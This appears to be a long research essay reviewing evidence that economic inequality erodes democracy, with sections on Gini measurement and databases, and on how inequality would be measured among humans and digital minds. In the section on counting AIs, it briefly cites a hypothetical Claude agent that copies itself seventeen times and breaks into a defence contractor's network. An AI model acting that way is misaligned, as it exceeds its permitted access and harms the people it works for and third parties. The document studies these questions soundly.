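The method cannot rule out a common cause that changes in some states and not in others, and party control could be one. Grumbach found that Republican control of both chambers of a state legislature was the strongest predictor of democratic decline. If a new majority redraws electoral districts and also cuts taxes on the rich, democracy will decline and wealth will concentrate even if neither affects the other. Schechtl includes party control and finds that growing Republican representation is associated with democratic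 backsliding where wealth inequality is rising. This could be because concentrated wealth and partisan politics reinforce each other, or because both follow from the same political shift.

Weaker democracy may cause inequality in these states too. In *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding*, Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues (2025) used the same democracy index to estimate how backsliding affects the economy. They identified episodes of sustained decline between 2000 and 2023, in 18 to 33 states depending on how severe a decline had to be. They estimated how each of these states would have fared without backsliding from the economic trends shared by states that never backslid, allowing each backsliding state to respond to those trends differently. They found that backsliding increased poverty and the share of income going to the top. Their explanation is that politicians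 who no longer fear losing elections have less reason to provide schools, infrastructure and other public goods.

Schechtl studied wealth inequality, while Boese-Schlosser and colleagues studied income inequality. Both papers could be right, in which case inequality and backsliding make each other worse. But a correlation between yearly changes, even with fixed effects, can't show how much of the change began with inequality and how much with backsliding. Findings from American states also apply only partly to whole countries, because a state can gerrymander its districts but remains subject to federal courts and a national constitution.

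The evidence of harm may still be strongest for wealth inequality. *Democracy in unequal times* (2024), a University of Nottingham thesis by Yujie Jia, followed 140 countries from 1970 to 2020. It found that income inequality had no significant effect on the quality of democracy, but that growing wealth inequality damaged it, mainly in countries that were already democratic, and that the damage grew over time. But Ansell and Samuels found no effect of wealth inequality either, so the contrast between income and wealth is a promising lead that needs more research.

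### An instrument that may not be one

*Poor and powerless* (Cole, 2018) uses outside instruments for inequality and finds clear harm. It covers up to 136 countries from 1981 to 2011. Its two outcomes are expert ratings of how equal rich and poor people are in political power and in civil liberties such as access to justice. For political power, the instruments are the proportion of people under 15, the proportion aged 65 or over, and infant mortality. For civil liberties, urban population growth replaces the proportion aged 65 or over.

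Using these instruments, Cole estimated that a ten-point rise in the Gini index reduces the political equality of rich and poor by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 using ordinary regression. A standard deviation is a typical difference between observations. For civil liberties, the estimated reductions were 0.48 with the instruments and 0.32 with ordinary regression. The effect on political equality was much larger in high-income countries, where ten additional Gini points were associated with a fall of about one standard deviation.

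The instruments predict inequality well, unlike Knutsen's savings rates. But they must also be connected to political equality only through inequality, and infant mortality is a poor choice because it may itself result from political inequality, which Cole wants to explain. Where poor people have little political power, clean water and clinics may reach them late, and more of their babies die. Age structure also affects politics directly, since young and old people vote, protest and organise differently.

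Cole used a standard test to check whether the different instruments lead to compatible answers, and found no sign of a problem. The test cannot detect a flaw that all the instruments share, and they all vary with a country's general level of development. Cole controls for national income, but income captures only part of development. Cole's main models also compare countries with one another, so a lasting national trait that the controls miss could account for part of the effect.

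Another test found no significant sign of endogeneity, so Cole preferred the smaller estimates from ordinary regression. But this null result is weak evidence that endogeneity is absent, because the estimate for political power doubled from 0.23 to 0.46 when Cole used the instruments, and the test could not distinguish the two.

Even a flawless version of this study would answer a different question from Rau and Stokes's, which is about democratic erosion. Political equality between rich and poor can decline a lot without any democratic erosion, though many people consider that decline reason enough to worry about a large gap.

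Krauss argues that no new data or statistical technique will ever establish a causal link between inequality and democracy across countries, partly because a change in one may affect the other within a year in some countries and only after decades in others. This prediction is too broad, because an event that changed inequality more or less at random in some countries would be informative, even if nobody has found a good one yet. But the claim is close to true of existing research. There are plausible reasons to think that inequality harms democracy, and several studies suggest that it does, but no design so far has convincingly separated its effect from reverse causation and common causes. The first premise of the inference to digital minds is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some support.

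### The same problem with digital minds

Endogeneity would probably be worse in a society with digital minds, because a few decisions could shape both the inequality between humans and digital minds and the political rules. Whoever designs a digital mind influences what it wants, including whether it cares about money or votes. Whoever owns it can keep what it earns, and whoever licenses it to customers can limit what work it does and how many instances run. These companies and individuals would have a strong interest in the laws on property and voting rights for digital minds, and the money to lobby for the ones they prefer.

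Suppose that in one country digital minds are legally property. They own nothing and cannot vote, and their earnings go to the firms that made them. In another country they are legal persons who may own property and vote, and they soon become much richer than humans because they work fast and copy themselves easily. Someone comparing the two countries would find that digital minds have political rights only where they are rich. This correlation would not show that wealth brought them the vote, because the law on their legal status determined both whether they could vote and whether they could become rich.

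The direction of the correlation would also depend on the law. The country that treats digital minds as persons has an enormous gap in their favour and a broad electorate. A third country that let them own property but allowed only humans to vote could have an equally large gap and a much narrower electorate. We could infer little about the state of democracy from the size of the gap unless we also knew who had set the rules, and why.

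Reverse causation would also remain a problem. Human voters who felt left behind might tax digital income heavily and narrow the gap, much as elected governments did in Mauritius. Digital minds with the vote might instead change the tax system in their own favour. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Acemoglu and colleagues point out that policy and inequality depend on who holds power in practice as well as who holds it by law. Rich people can try to persuade poor people, but they have never been able to set poor people's preferences in advance. A firm that designed a million digital minds might shape what they would vote for, and so keep a great deal of practical power after they got the vote.

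The statistical remedies would run into trouble for the same reasons. Fixed effects would not help, because a reform of legal status would change the gap and the electorate at once. System GMM assumes that past inequality is unrelated to later political shocks, but a company that expected digital minds to get the vote in ten years could start designing them with that in mind today. Even a fall in the price of computer chips, which comes from outside politics, would probably fail as an instrument. Cheaper chips could make digital minds richer, but they would also make them more numerous, and in a democracy numbers affect politics directly.

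Even if inequality and weak democracy had common causes, very rich digital minds or their owners could still use their wealth to influence politics. But the cause matters for what a government should do. In the Stone Center interview, Schechtl suggests responding to concentrated wealth by either reducing the concentration or limiting what money can buy in politics. Both responses might fail to address the main problem between humans and digital minds. Even if a tax narrowed the wealth gap between the two groups and strict campaign finance laws kept that wealth out of elections, the designers could still decide what the digital minds wanted and how many of them there would be.

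## How much depends on how inequality and democracy are measured?

Every estimate in this research relates a measure of inequality to a measure of democracy, and researchers have to construct both. Careful researchers can arrive at Gini coefficients several points apart for the same country in the same year. In Rau and Stokes's simplest model, a difference of four Gini points changes the odds of democratic erosion by about 30%, so a difference in definitions can be mistaken for a political difference between countries. Political scientists also disagree about whether democracy has declined worldwide.

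### How a Gini coefficient is made

Statisticians usually start from a survey of what households earn or spend. Jenkins explains in *World Income Inequality Databases* (2014) that they then face several choices, most of which shift the result in a predictable direction. Surveys tend to record consumption in poor countries and income in rich ones. Consumption is usually more equal than income, so a poor country can look more equal than it is when compared with a rich one. Income is also more equal when measured after taxes and benefits rather than before them, and over a year rather than a week.

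Households also differ in size. A couple with two children and $4,200 a month has $1,050 per person, but people who live together need less money each because they share a home. A common European method therefore counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. The family then counts as 2.1 people and has the same living standard as a single person with $2,000. Finally, the statistician can count each household once or count everyone in it.

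The US Census Bureau's published Gini coefficient treats every household the same, whatever its size. Researchers with access to the same confidential records recalculated it for individuals, adjusting for household size, and got figures 2.7 to 4.1 points lower. Because the difference varied from year to year, subtracting a fixed amount would not make the two series comparable. The data for China are worse. The database that Jenkins examined had 34 figures for the whole country, based on six combinations of definitions. Two of the 1995 figures, from different surveys, were far apart even though they used the same definition.

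Surveys also miss much of the income at the top. Krauss notes that they rarely capture the very rich or the very poor. Rich households are less likely to take part, and those that do tend to underreport income from capital and businesses. Jenkins (2021) describes correcting for this by giving more weight to the rich households that did answer or by replacing the highest survey incomes with figures from tax records. Both methods require a statistical model. The correction can be large. If a survey finds a Gini of 40 but misses a top 1% that receives 10% of all income, the true Gini is about 45.

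### Three databases

Most political scientists who compare many countries download their inequality figures from a database. The three main ones have confusingly similar names.

| Database | What it provides | Coverage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Income Inequality Database (WIID) | Published estimates collected from many sources | 161 countries in the 2008 version that Jenkins examined | Definitions differ between countries and years |
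| Standardized World Income Inequality Database (SWIID) | Ginis before and after taxes and benefits, converted to one definition | 199 countries, from 1960 | Many figures are estimates of what a comparable survey would have found |
| World Inequality Database (WID) | Top shares and Ginis for income before tax, income after tax, and wealth | 216 countries and territories, yearly from 1980 | Most countries' wealth figures are estimates based on income |

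A United Nations research institute compiles WIID from other databases, statistical offices and independent papers (UNU-WIDER, *Version Note*, 2023). The political scientist Frederick Solt created SWIID, and his *Standardized World Income Inequality Database* describes the current version, from April 2026. The economists behind WID combine surveys with tax records and national accounts. *WID Income and Wealth Distributional Series* (Arias-Osorio, Bauluz and colleagues, 2025) explains WID's coverage.

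### How SWIID fills the gaps

SWIID takes as its standard the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS), which calculates comparable Ginis from the original survey records. Where LIS has no figure, SWIID imputes one, meaning that it estimates the missing value from related data. In simplified form, with invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Suppose that the only Gini for a country in 2003 is 45, for income before tax.
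2. In 2000 the same country has both a before-tax Gini of 44 and an LIS figure of 37.4 for income after tax. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.85.
3. Multiplying 45 by 0.85 gives an estimate of about 38 for 2003.
4. Because the ratio is uncertain, SWIID supplies 100 plausible values around the estimate. It also smooths the series over time.

If a country has no year with both figures, SWIID uses a ratio from the country's region or a broader group of countries. Jenkins found this implausible because one region in version 4.0 included China, Bangladesh, Turkey and Fiji, which have very different tax systems. For Kenya in 1964, the 100 values spanned 75 points on a 100-point scale. Jenkins also thought the smoothing hid real changes, such as part of the rise in British inequality between 1977 and 1990, and conditionally recommended WIID over SWIID.

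In *On the assessment and use of cross-national income inequality datasets*, Solt (2015) replied that Jenkins had reviewed an outdated version of the SWIID and had wrongly described every figure as imputed. More than half of the figures in the newer version relied on ratios from within the same country. Solt also compared earlier SWIID estimates with LIS figures released later and found substantial and statistically significant differences in 7% of cases, compared with 21% for carefully selected WIID figures.

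Solt then examined the alternative of choosing among WIID's figures by hand. Jenkins had done this in an example that related inequality to inflation and unemployment in rich countries. When Solt replaced Jenkins's series for the United States and Australia with longer ones, all the statistically significant results in one of the two models disappeared.

Solt has the better argument for countries with plenty of data, where the predictions did well and selection by hand leaves too much to the researcher. But a comparison with LIS can only use countries that LIS covers, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the predictions are for places like Kenya in the 1960s. The same limit applies to Solt's later tests in *Measuring Income Inequality Across Countries and Over Time* (2020), which predicted LIS figures for single observations and for whole countries.

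Poor data may also help explain why many studies find no effect of income inequality on democracy. Random errors in the Gini blur the difference between equal and unequal countries, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. Fixed effects can make this worse, because the errors can easily be larger than the small changes in inequality within each country.

### The dispute over American top incomes

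Economists disagree about how much of the national income goes to the richest Americans, even though the United States has unusually detailed tax records. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest 1% received about 19% of national income before tax in 2019, far more than in 1980. In a 2024 article, the government economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter put the 2019 share at about 14%. They put the share after taxes and transfers at about 9%, little changed since the early 1960s.

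Both teams start from tax returns and have to decide who received the income that the returns leave out. In a summary included in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter calls the treatment of underreported income the most consequential difference between them. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign it largely in proportion to reported income, so much of it goes to the top of the income distribution. Auten and Splinter rely on tax audits, which find much of it further down the distribution.

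Suppose people report $100 of income, $18 of which goes to the top 1%, and another $10 goes unreported. If the top 1% also received 18% of the unreported money, its share stays at 18%. If it received only 50 cents of the $10, its share falls to 16.8%. Auten and Splinter have direct evidence from audits, but, as their opponents point out, audits are poor at uncovering offshore accounts and complicated partnerships. The truth could lie between the two estimates. Saez and Zucman have since changed their treatment of retirement income, though Splinter considers this only a partial correction.

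In Rau and Stokes's data, American democracy began to erode in 2016. Piketty, Saez and Zucman's figures show income becoming more concentrated at the top for decades before that, while Auten and Splinter's after-tax figures show almost no increase. The dispute matters less for Rau and Stokes's comparison of countries, because the United States is only one case in it. But researchers who use WID's American wealth series are relying on Saez and Zucman's work, even if they take no position on the dispute.

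### Wealth, income, land and wages

Jia's thesis *Democracy in unequal times* found harm to democracy from wealth inequality but not from income inequality. It measured income inequality by after-tax Gini coefficients from SWIID, wealth inequality by the richest 1%'s share of wealth from WID, and democracy by V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections.

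Jia's corrected fixed-effects model gives similar estimates for income and wealth inequality. A 10-point rise in the income Gini is associated with a fall of 1.6 points in the democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% range −4.1 to +0.9). A 10-point rise in the top 1% wealth share is associated with a fall of 1.5 points (−2.8 to −0.1). Only the wealth estimate is statistically significant, because it is more precise. The estimates differ more with system GMM, ranging from −0.7 to +2.6 for income and from −3.2 to −4.1 for wealth.

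The long-run effect of wealth inequality is much less certain. Jia calculates it by dividing the five-year effect by the share of the democracy score that does not carry over to the next period. That share is 28% in the fixed-effects model and about 13% in the system GMM models, so the same five-year effect would imply a long-run effect more than twice as large in the GMM models. A nine-point rise in the top 1% wealth share, which is one standard deviation, eventually lowers the democracy score by about 5 points in the fixed-effects model and 23 to 30 points in the GMM models.

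A more serious problem is that direct data on the distribution of wealth are rare. Bajard, Bauluz and colleagues (2025), in *Global wealth inequality on WID.world*, list 34 countries that have them, which together hold about three quarters of the world's household wealth. For the others, WID estimates the distribution of wealth from income inequality. It ranks all countries and years by the share of pre-tax income that goes to the top 10%. It then averages the wealth distributions of the countries with data, and gives more weight to those with a similar rank:

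weight = exp(−½ × (distance in the ranking ÷ 0.27)²)

The ranking runs from 0 to 1. A country with the same rank gets a weight of 1, a country 0.27 away gets 0.61, and a country 0.54 away gets 0.14. WID then adjusts the very top to match the *Forbes* lists of billionaires. Bajard and colleagues say their estimates "remain unsatisfactory" and ask for better surveys and tax data.

Jia finished the thesis in 2024, before this version, but *Global wealth inequality on WID.world* (Chancel and Piketty, 2023) describes nearly the same procedure. The thesis covers wealth inequality in 138 countries, but only 34 countries have data, so the figures for roughly 100 of the 138 probably contain no direct information about wealth apart from the billionaires. Of the eroding democracies, Hungary, India and the United States are among the 34, but Bolivia, Ecuador, the Philippines, Senegal, Turkey and Venezuela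 are not. Jia's contrast between wealth and income may therefore be partly a contrast between two measures of income inequality, the top share before tax and the Gini after tax.

The wealth and income data also cover different periods. The thesis starts in 1970, but WID's imputed wealth series used to begin in 1995, which probably explains why the thesis has 710 observations for wealth and 964 for income. If so, the wealth result mostly describes the years since the mid-1990s. When Jia included both kinds of inequality in one model, and so used the same observations for each, the harm from wealth inequality remained, though the evidence was weaker in the models with few controls. The difference in period is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the wealth and income results differ.

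Other measures give different results again. According to Jia's literature review, Ansell and Samuels found, as they had predicted, that income inequality promotes democratisation and land inequality hinders it. The same review cites Bagchi and Fagerstrom, who found that fortunes built on political connections harmed democracy but that inherited wealth and overall wealth inequality did not. That finding is hard to interpret because weak democracy may itself produce politically connected fortunes. Knutsen's results on the stability of democracies also depended on using wage shares instead of Gini coefficients.

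Land inequality mostly concerns an old rural elite, while the wage share in manufacturing concerns factory owners and their employees. Two countries could therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures even if the data were accurate. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of inequality to have the same political effects.

### Can experts measure democratic decline?

Researchers also disagree about how to measure democracy. Krauss criticises sorting countries into democracies and non-democracies, because a small change in a biased index can move a country from one category to the other. V-Dem's continuous ratings avoid this problem but depend heavily on experts' judgement.

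In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether experts were rating democracy lower simply because they had become more pessimistic. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade in indicators that require little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They suggested that constant news about democratic backsliding might have led experts to give harsher ratings, but acknowledged that leaders might be undermining democracy in ways that such indicators miss.

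A group of V-Dem researchers led by Knutsen defended the ratings, arguing that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means. They also found little evidence in V-Dem's data that growing pessimism explained the decline. Their first point is especially relevant to erosion, because a government that takes over the courts and the broadcasters may still hold elections on schedule, respect term limits, and even lose occasionally. But V-Dem's researchers have an interest in the outcome, and no test can fully settle how an expert would have rated the same events 20 years earlier.

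Greater pessimism among experts would not necessarily undermine the link with inequality. If experts marked every country down by the same amount, controlling for the calendar year would remove much of the effect. Some countries close to the threshold would wrongly count as eroding, but if they were no more unequal than others, these errors would weaken the association. Pessimism would create a false association only if experts became harsher towards unequal countries in particular, perhaps because they regard inequality as a warning sign and read ambiguous events accordingly. Rau and Stokes's result survived the removal of three disputed countries, which is reassuring about individual codings but does not rule out such a bias.

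Little and Meng's main finding also concerns a global average, which can stay level while democracy erodes in some countries and improves in others. Jia shows that the average decline in liberal democracy over the past two decades is larger when countries are weighted by population than when each counts equally. Rau and Stokes ask which democracies erode, a question that makes sense whether or not the world as a whole is becoming less democratic.

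### Which inequality, and which decline?

Anyone who applies this research to digital minds has to choose a kind of inequality and a kind of political decline before choosing an estimate. Solt, following earlier work by the economists Anthony Atkinson and Andrea Brandolini, argues that the theory should determine the measure. Theories about voters and taxes should be tested with income before taxes and benefits, because income afterwards already reflects what the voters decided. Jia prefers after-tax income, arguing that it better represents the resources people can use in politics. Rau and Stokes use after-tax income, which fits their account of resentful voters better than the tax argument.

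Evidence on concentrated wealth and on political equality between rich and poor is relevant to the fear that the few human owners of digital minds would buy political influence. Rau and Stokes's results, which do not cover coups, are more relevant to the fear that an elected leader would exploit resentment of rich digital minds and weaken the courts. None of these measures applies to worries about poor digital minds until someone decides whether digital minds count as part of the population.

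Mixing wealth and income measures could produce very large errors. Rau and Stokes estimated their equation from after-tax income. Putting in the average wealth Gini of 74 instead of the average income Gini of 41 would make the predicted odds of erosion about nine times as high for the same countries.

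## How would inequality be measured in a society with digital minds?

To calculate a Gini coefficient, a statistician needs to know who belongs to the population and what each member has. Disputes over surveys and tax records are about what people have, and nobody seriously disputes how many people there are. In a society with digital minds, the size of the population would also be in doubt, and measured inequality could range from extreme to almost zero depending on what statisticians counted as a member.

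### What counts as one digital mind

Suppose that a company runs one AI model on 20,000 sets of chips, which together handle a million conversations. If there are minds in this system, philosophers disagree about how many. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the main candidates, which give these counts:

| What counts as one mind | Minds in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
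| The model, meaning its design and trained weights | 1 | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| A physical instance, meaning a set of chips running the model | 20,000 | A conversation can move between machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
| A virtual instance, meaning the model at work in one conversation | 1 million | The company may switch to another model partway through |
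| A thread, meaning a whole conversation, whichever models take part | 1 million | One mind extends over several machines and models |

Jonathan Birch, whose view others reject, thinks that the only plausible candidates for consciousness in a language model are its physical implementation and the single calculation that produces the next word or part of a word. If each such calculation were a conscious subject, a short conversation could contain thousands of subjects.

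Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance the strongest of the established candidates. When a language model produces a word, it draws on the transcript and on stored results of its own earlier processing, and they think these connections are rich enough to sustain a single mind through a conversation. They also propose two new candidates based on personas, the characters a model can adopt. A mind might be one persona within a conversation, or one persona of the model as a whole. They accept that there may be no single correct answer.

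Lawyers have the same difficulty when deciding whom to punish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and eventually breaks into a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the Claudes are one agent or eighteen, and they want a unit with stable goals that a court can punish. Philosophers interested in welfare want a unit that can be benefited or harmed. A statistician studying inequality needs a unit that can have an income, so a virtual instance that ends with the conversation is an awkward choice.

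### How the count changes the Gini

In Bostrom and Shulman's division, humans hold 0.01% of all resources. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and, for example, 1 billion digital minds, and resources are split equally within each group. Humans are then the poorer group and make up 88.9% of the population. The Gini is their share of the population minus their share of the resources, or about 88.9.

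| Digital minds counted | Human share of the population | Resources per digital mind compared with per human | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 8 trillion times as much | almost 100 |
| 1 billion | 88.9% | 80,000 times as much | 88.9 |
| 8 billion | 50% | 10,000 times as much | 50 |
| 8 trillion | 0.1% | 10 times as much | 0.09 |
| 80 trillion | 0.01% | the same | 0 |
| 800 trillion | 0.001% | a tenth as much | 0.009 |

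In the last row digital minds have become the poorer group, with a tenth as much per head as humans. But humans hold the same 0.01% in every row, and the same companies or machines could control the same computers, factories and bank accounts throughout. Counting 22 billion digital minds instead of 13 billion would be enough to lower the Gini from that of the United States (38.4) to that of Sweden (26.4).

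Top shares have the same weakness. The richest 1% of this population hold 99.99% of everything if there are ten digital minds, 9% if there are 1 billion, and 2% if there are 8 billion.

Duplicating everyone in a society would leave the Gini unchanged. It falls in the example because only one group multiplies. A rich digital mind could therefore make society look more equal by splitting itself and its savings into a thousand copies, and a government could meet a Gini target by licensing more copies.

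Real groups would also be unequal internally, which would raise the Gini but would not solve the problem. Once digital minds make up nearly the whole population, the Gini mostly measures inequality among them and barely reflects the gap between them and humans.

### How many digital minds there might be

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in February and March 2025. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Respondents had to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that any digital mind would exist by 2040.

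The survey asked how long it would then take for the total welfare capacity of all digital minds (their capacity to be benefited or harmed in ways that matter morally) to match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Respondents disagreed widely. Among those who did not answer "never", the average for a trillion was almost 500 years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

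If each digital mind had the same welfare capacity as a human, the median answers would mean 1 billion digital minds after five years and 1 trillion after ten. With resources still divided as in the table, the Gini would fall from 88.9 in year five to 0.8 in year ten. But the survey did not forecast the number of minds. Caviola and Saad considered giving respondents a rule for counting individual minds but could not find a suitable one. The welfare capacity of a billion humans could belong to a billion digital minds, which would give a Gini of 88.9, or to a million digital minds with a thousand times a human's capacity each, which would give 99.98. One respondent thought that today's leading language models might already have a large total capacity, spread over many brief moments of experience, and so chose to answer for minds in a form that people would recognise.

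*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many digital minds there will be. It counts systems that show enough outward signs of a mind, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. The unit is the role a system plays for its users, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred digital minds. This rule is sensible for predicting demand, but it only stipulates an answer to the philosophical question of what counts as one mind.

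Based on likely demand, Shiller's median forecast is 253 million digital minds in 2035, with a 2.5% chance of more than 20 billion. A separate estimate, based on the supply of computer chips, is 532 million for the same year under moderate assumptions and 13.8 billion under optimistic ones. In the example, the Gini is 97 with 253 million digital minds and 28 with 20 billion. So even with a fixed counting rule, uncertainty about the number of digital minds in 2035 means that measured inequality could be anywhere from far above South Africa's to nearly as low as Sweden's.

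### Hanson on inequality among copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out in unusual detail what inequality might look like in an economy of brain emulations, or ems, which can be copied. To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model of them on a computer. The em would think and feel much like the person they scanned. Today's leading AI systems are not emulations, and they have gone further than Hanson expected other AI to get before emulations arrived. But much of his argument depends only on minds being cheap to copy, which would be true of either kind.

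Shulman and Bostrom argue that competition between copies would push digital workers' wages down towards their running costs. Hanson estimates that once about a thousand people have become ems and compete for work, almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. Pay would then vary less than it does today, and office workers would earn about as much as manual workers.

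Groups of copies, however, would be extremely unequal. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and in the introduction to *The Age of Em* he expects most ems to belong to the clans of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. Suppose that every em earns the same and that the sizes of a thousand clans follow a pattern common among cities, with the second largest half the size of the largest, the third a third of its size, and so on. The Gini among individual ems is 0. The Gini for total income among clans is 73, and the largest clan receives 13% of all em income. Hanson expects roughly this kind of concentration, but writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that probably no clan would hold more than a third of the total.

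Humans in this economy live mostly on their investments. In *Em Redistribution*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the typical em would have less money than the poorest human, so a welfare system based on individual income would take from humans and give to ems. It would also favour the most successful clans. Most humans would create at most a few well-provided ems, but some would give rise to enormous clans whose members earn barely enough to run. Those members would qualify for help even though their clans would be among the richest and most powerful groups in society. Hanson doubts that governments would redistribute between clans according to size, since they have rarely taken from large families to give to small ones.

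Ems with nearly equal wages could still have very unequal wealth. An em could live as long as it could pay for hardware, so a careful one might reinvest its savings for far longer than any human can. Hanson estimates in *Future Wealth Inequity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the richest individual might hold about 4% of the world's wealth, compared with 0.04% when the post appeared. In the distribution he uses, wealth also becomes more concentrated as the population grows, so the number of ems affects measured inequality even in a population made up only of ems.

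A reader of Hanson's blog objected that a census could not count ems, because firms would call up em software when they needed it, run it as part of a larger computation and then erase it, leaving no lasting individuals. Hanson's own scenario partly supports this objection, since most ems at any moment are temporary copies made for a task lasting a few hours. If one machine ran three-hour copies one after another, a statistician would count one em at any moment but 2,920 over a year.

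### Speed, living costs and hardware

Even if researchers agreed on how to count digital minds, they would still have to decide how to compare a digital mind's resources with a human's. Digital minds could run at very different speeds, and Hanson expects the typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human. An em that ran at that speed and earned $50,000 a year would have $50 for each year it experienced. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life adds. But weighting the population by subjective time would count 8 billion digital minds running at a thousand times human speed as 8 trillion, and the Gini in the example would drop from 50 to 0.09.

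Adjusting for idle time has the opposite effect. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would run for six hours a week, so a billion of them would amount to about 36 million minds running continuously. Counting them as 36 million minds instead of a billion would raise the Gini from 88.9 to 99.5.

Voting raises the same question. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible, but only with intrusive monitoring of how fast each em runs.

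Living costs would differ too. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would make a digital mind's living costs 120 times lower. At 800 trillion digital minds, each has a tenth of what a human has but is twelve times better off relative to living costs. The usual adjustment for household size would not correct for this, because it assumes that everyone has similar needs. Hanson notes that an aid programme that took ems' low living costs into account might press human recipients to become ems to save money.

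Hardware is even harder to classify. A digital mind that owns the computer it runs on could sell it, rent it out or borrow against it, which makes the computer look like wealth. But as Arbel and colleagues point out, an AI cannot run without computing power, so selling the computer might mean death. That makes the computer look more like part of a body, and statisticians leave out a person's brain and kidneys when they measure human wealth. A digital mind that owns nothing but its computer may be richer than many humans if the computer counts as wealth, but has no wealth if the computer counts as a body.

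The choice also affects Hanson's claim that em wages would be nearly equal. Suppose two ems pay the same rent for their hardware, and one earns exactly enough to cover it while the other earns four times as much. After rent, the first has nothing left and the second keeps three quarters of its pay.

A reasonable compromise would be to treat the hardware a digital mind needs to run at some basic speed as its body, and anything beyond that as wealth. But someone would have to choose the basic speed, and the human body offers no guide. Even the hardware counted as a body would also be exposed to theft, as property is. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copies of one mind could easily take over hardware that another mind occupies, whereas a stolen human brain would be of little use to a thief.

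### Measures closer to the political danger

The simplest alternative to the Gini is the share of resources that each group holds. Humans hold 0.01% in every row of the table, and copying digital minds or counting them differently does not change that. Group shares are more informative than the Gini about whether one side could outspend the other on lobbying or campaigns.

Group shares don't measure how money is distributed within each group. If ten people owned all the digital minds and everything the minds earned, the human share would be 100%, but the other humans could still be in great danger. Group shares also don't reflect the number of voters in each group, which matters if digital minds can vote.

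A large share also does not guarantee control. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that humans would not be marginal in an economy they mostly owned, and that ems would dominate them no more than employees dominate a company's shareholders. But Caplan also doubted that this ownership would last. Ems live so fast that about a hundred of their generations could pass in one human year, and a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize human property would add up to about 40% a year. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent.

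In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan argues that this danger arises only if ems have human-like psychology, and he expects humans to remain in charge if ems are more like robots. The human share of wealth would be the same in both cases, so measuring it would not show which case we are in.

Another option is to count owners instead of minds. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would count as one owner in the statistics, however many AI instances it used. Arbel and colleagues also expect each corporation to develop consistent goals, because its AI managers would risk losing its money and computing power if they shared authority with AIs that had different goals. However, they propose the algorithmic corporation as a way to settle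 liability for harm, not to measure inequality.

A rich person could still set up a thousand such corporations, so a statistician would have to trace each one to its human owners. This would measure the concentration of human ownership well, but it would miss cases in which the AI managers make all the important decisions while the human owners only collect the profits.

Control of decisive assets is the measure closest to what people fear. These assets might include computing power, electricity, weapons, communication networks and the ability to copy digital minds or shut them down. Humans who had only 0.01% of all wealth but controlled the power stations and the security forces might be much safer than humans who had half of all wealth and controlled neither. Legal ownership would be a poor guide to such control. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could hack or replace a population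 of digital minds, leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces.

However, nobody can be sure in advance which assets will prove decisive, and those who control them may have good reason to hide it. Many small owners can also be as powerful as one large owner if they act together, which copies of a single mind might find easy. And control of assets has little to do with the resentment that Rau and Stokes believe helps elected leaders weaken democracy. That resentment depends on whom voters see as rich. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that an average user can recognise Claude from its behaviour without knowing what a model or an instance is. Voters might therefore resent Claude as a single, enormously rich individual, even if a statistician would count a million instances of modest means.

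Researchers who adopted any of these alternatives would also be unable to use Rau and Stokes's estimates, which are based on the Gini coefficient. To estimate the risk of democratic erosion associated with a group's share of resources or its control of power stations, they would first have to measure those things across many countries and compare them with the record of democratic erosion.

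## What happens when the models are pushed to gaps larger than any observed?

Suppose that statisticians agreed on how to count digital minds, and that a society humans shared with them turned out to have a Gini of 99. Rau and Stokes estimated their simplest equation from human democracies, but anyone can put 99 into it. Rearranged to give the risk that a democracy is eroding in a given year, the equation is:

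risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(4.934 − 0.067 × Gini))

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. At a Gini of 99 the power is 4.934 − 6.633 = −1.699, and the risk is about 85%.

South Africa has the highest predicted risk in the data, 31%, which implies a Gini of about 62, so the data contain no democracy with a Gini between 62 and 99. The 85% figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape across this 37-point range, which is slightly wider than the difference between Sweden's Gini and South Africa's.

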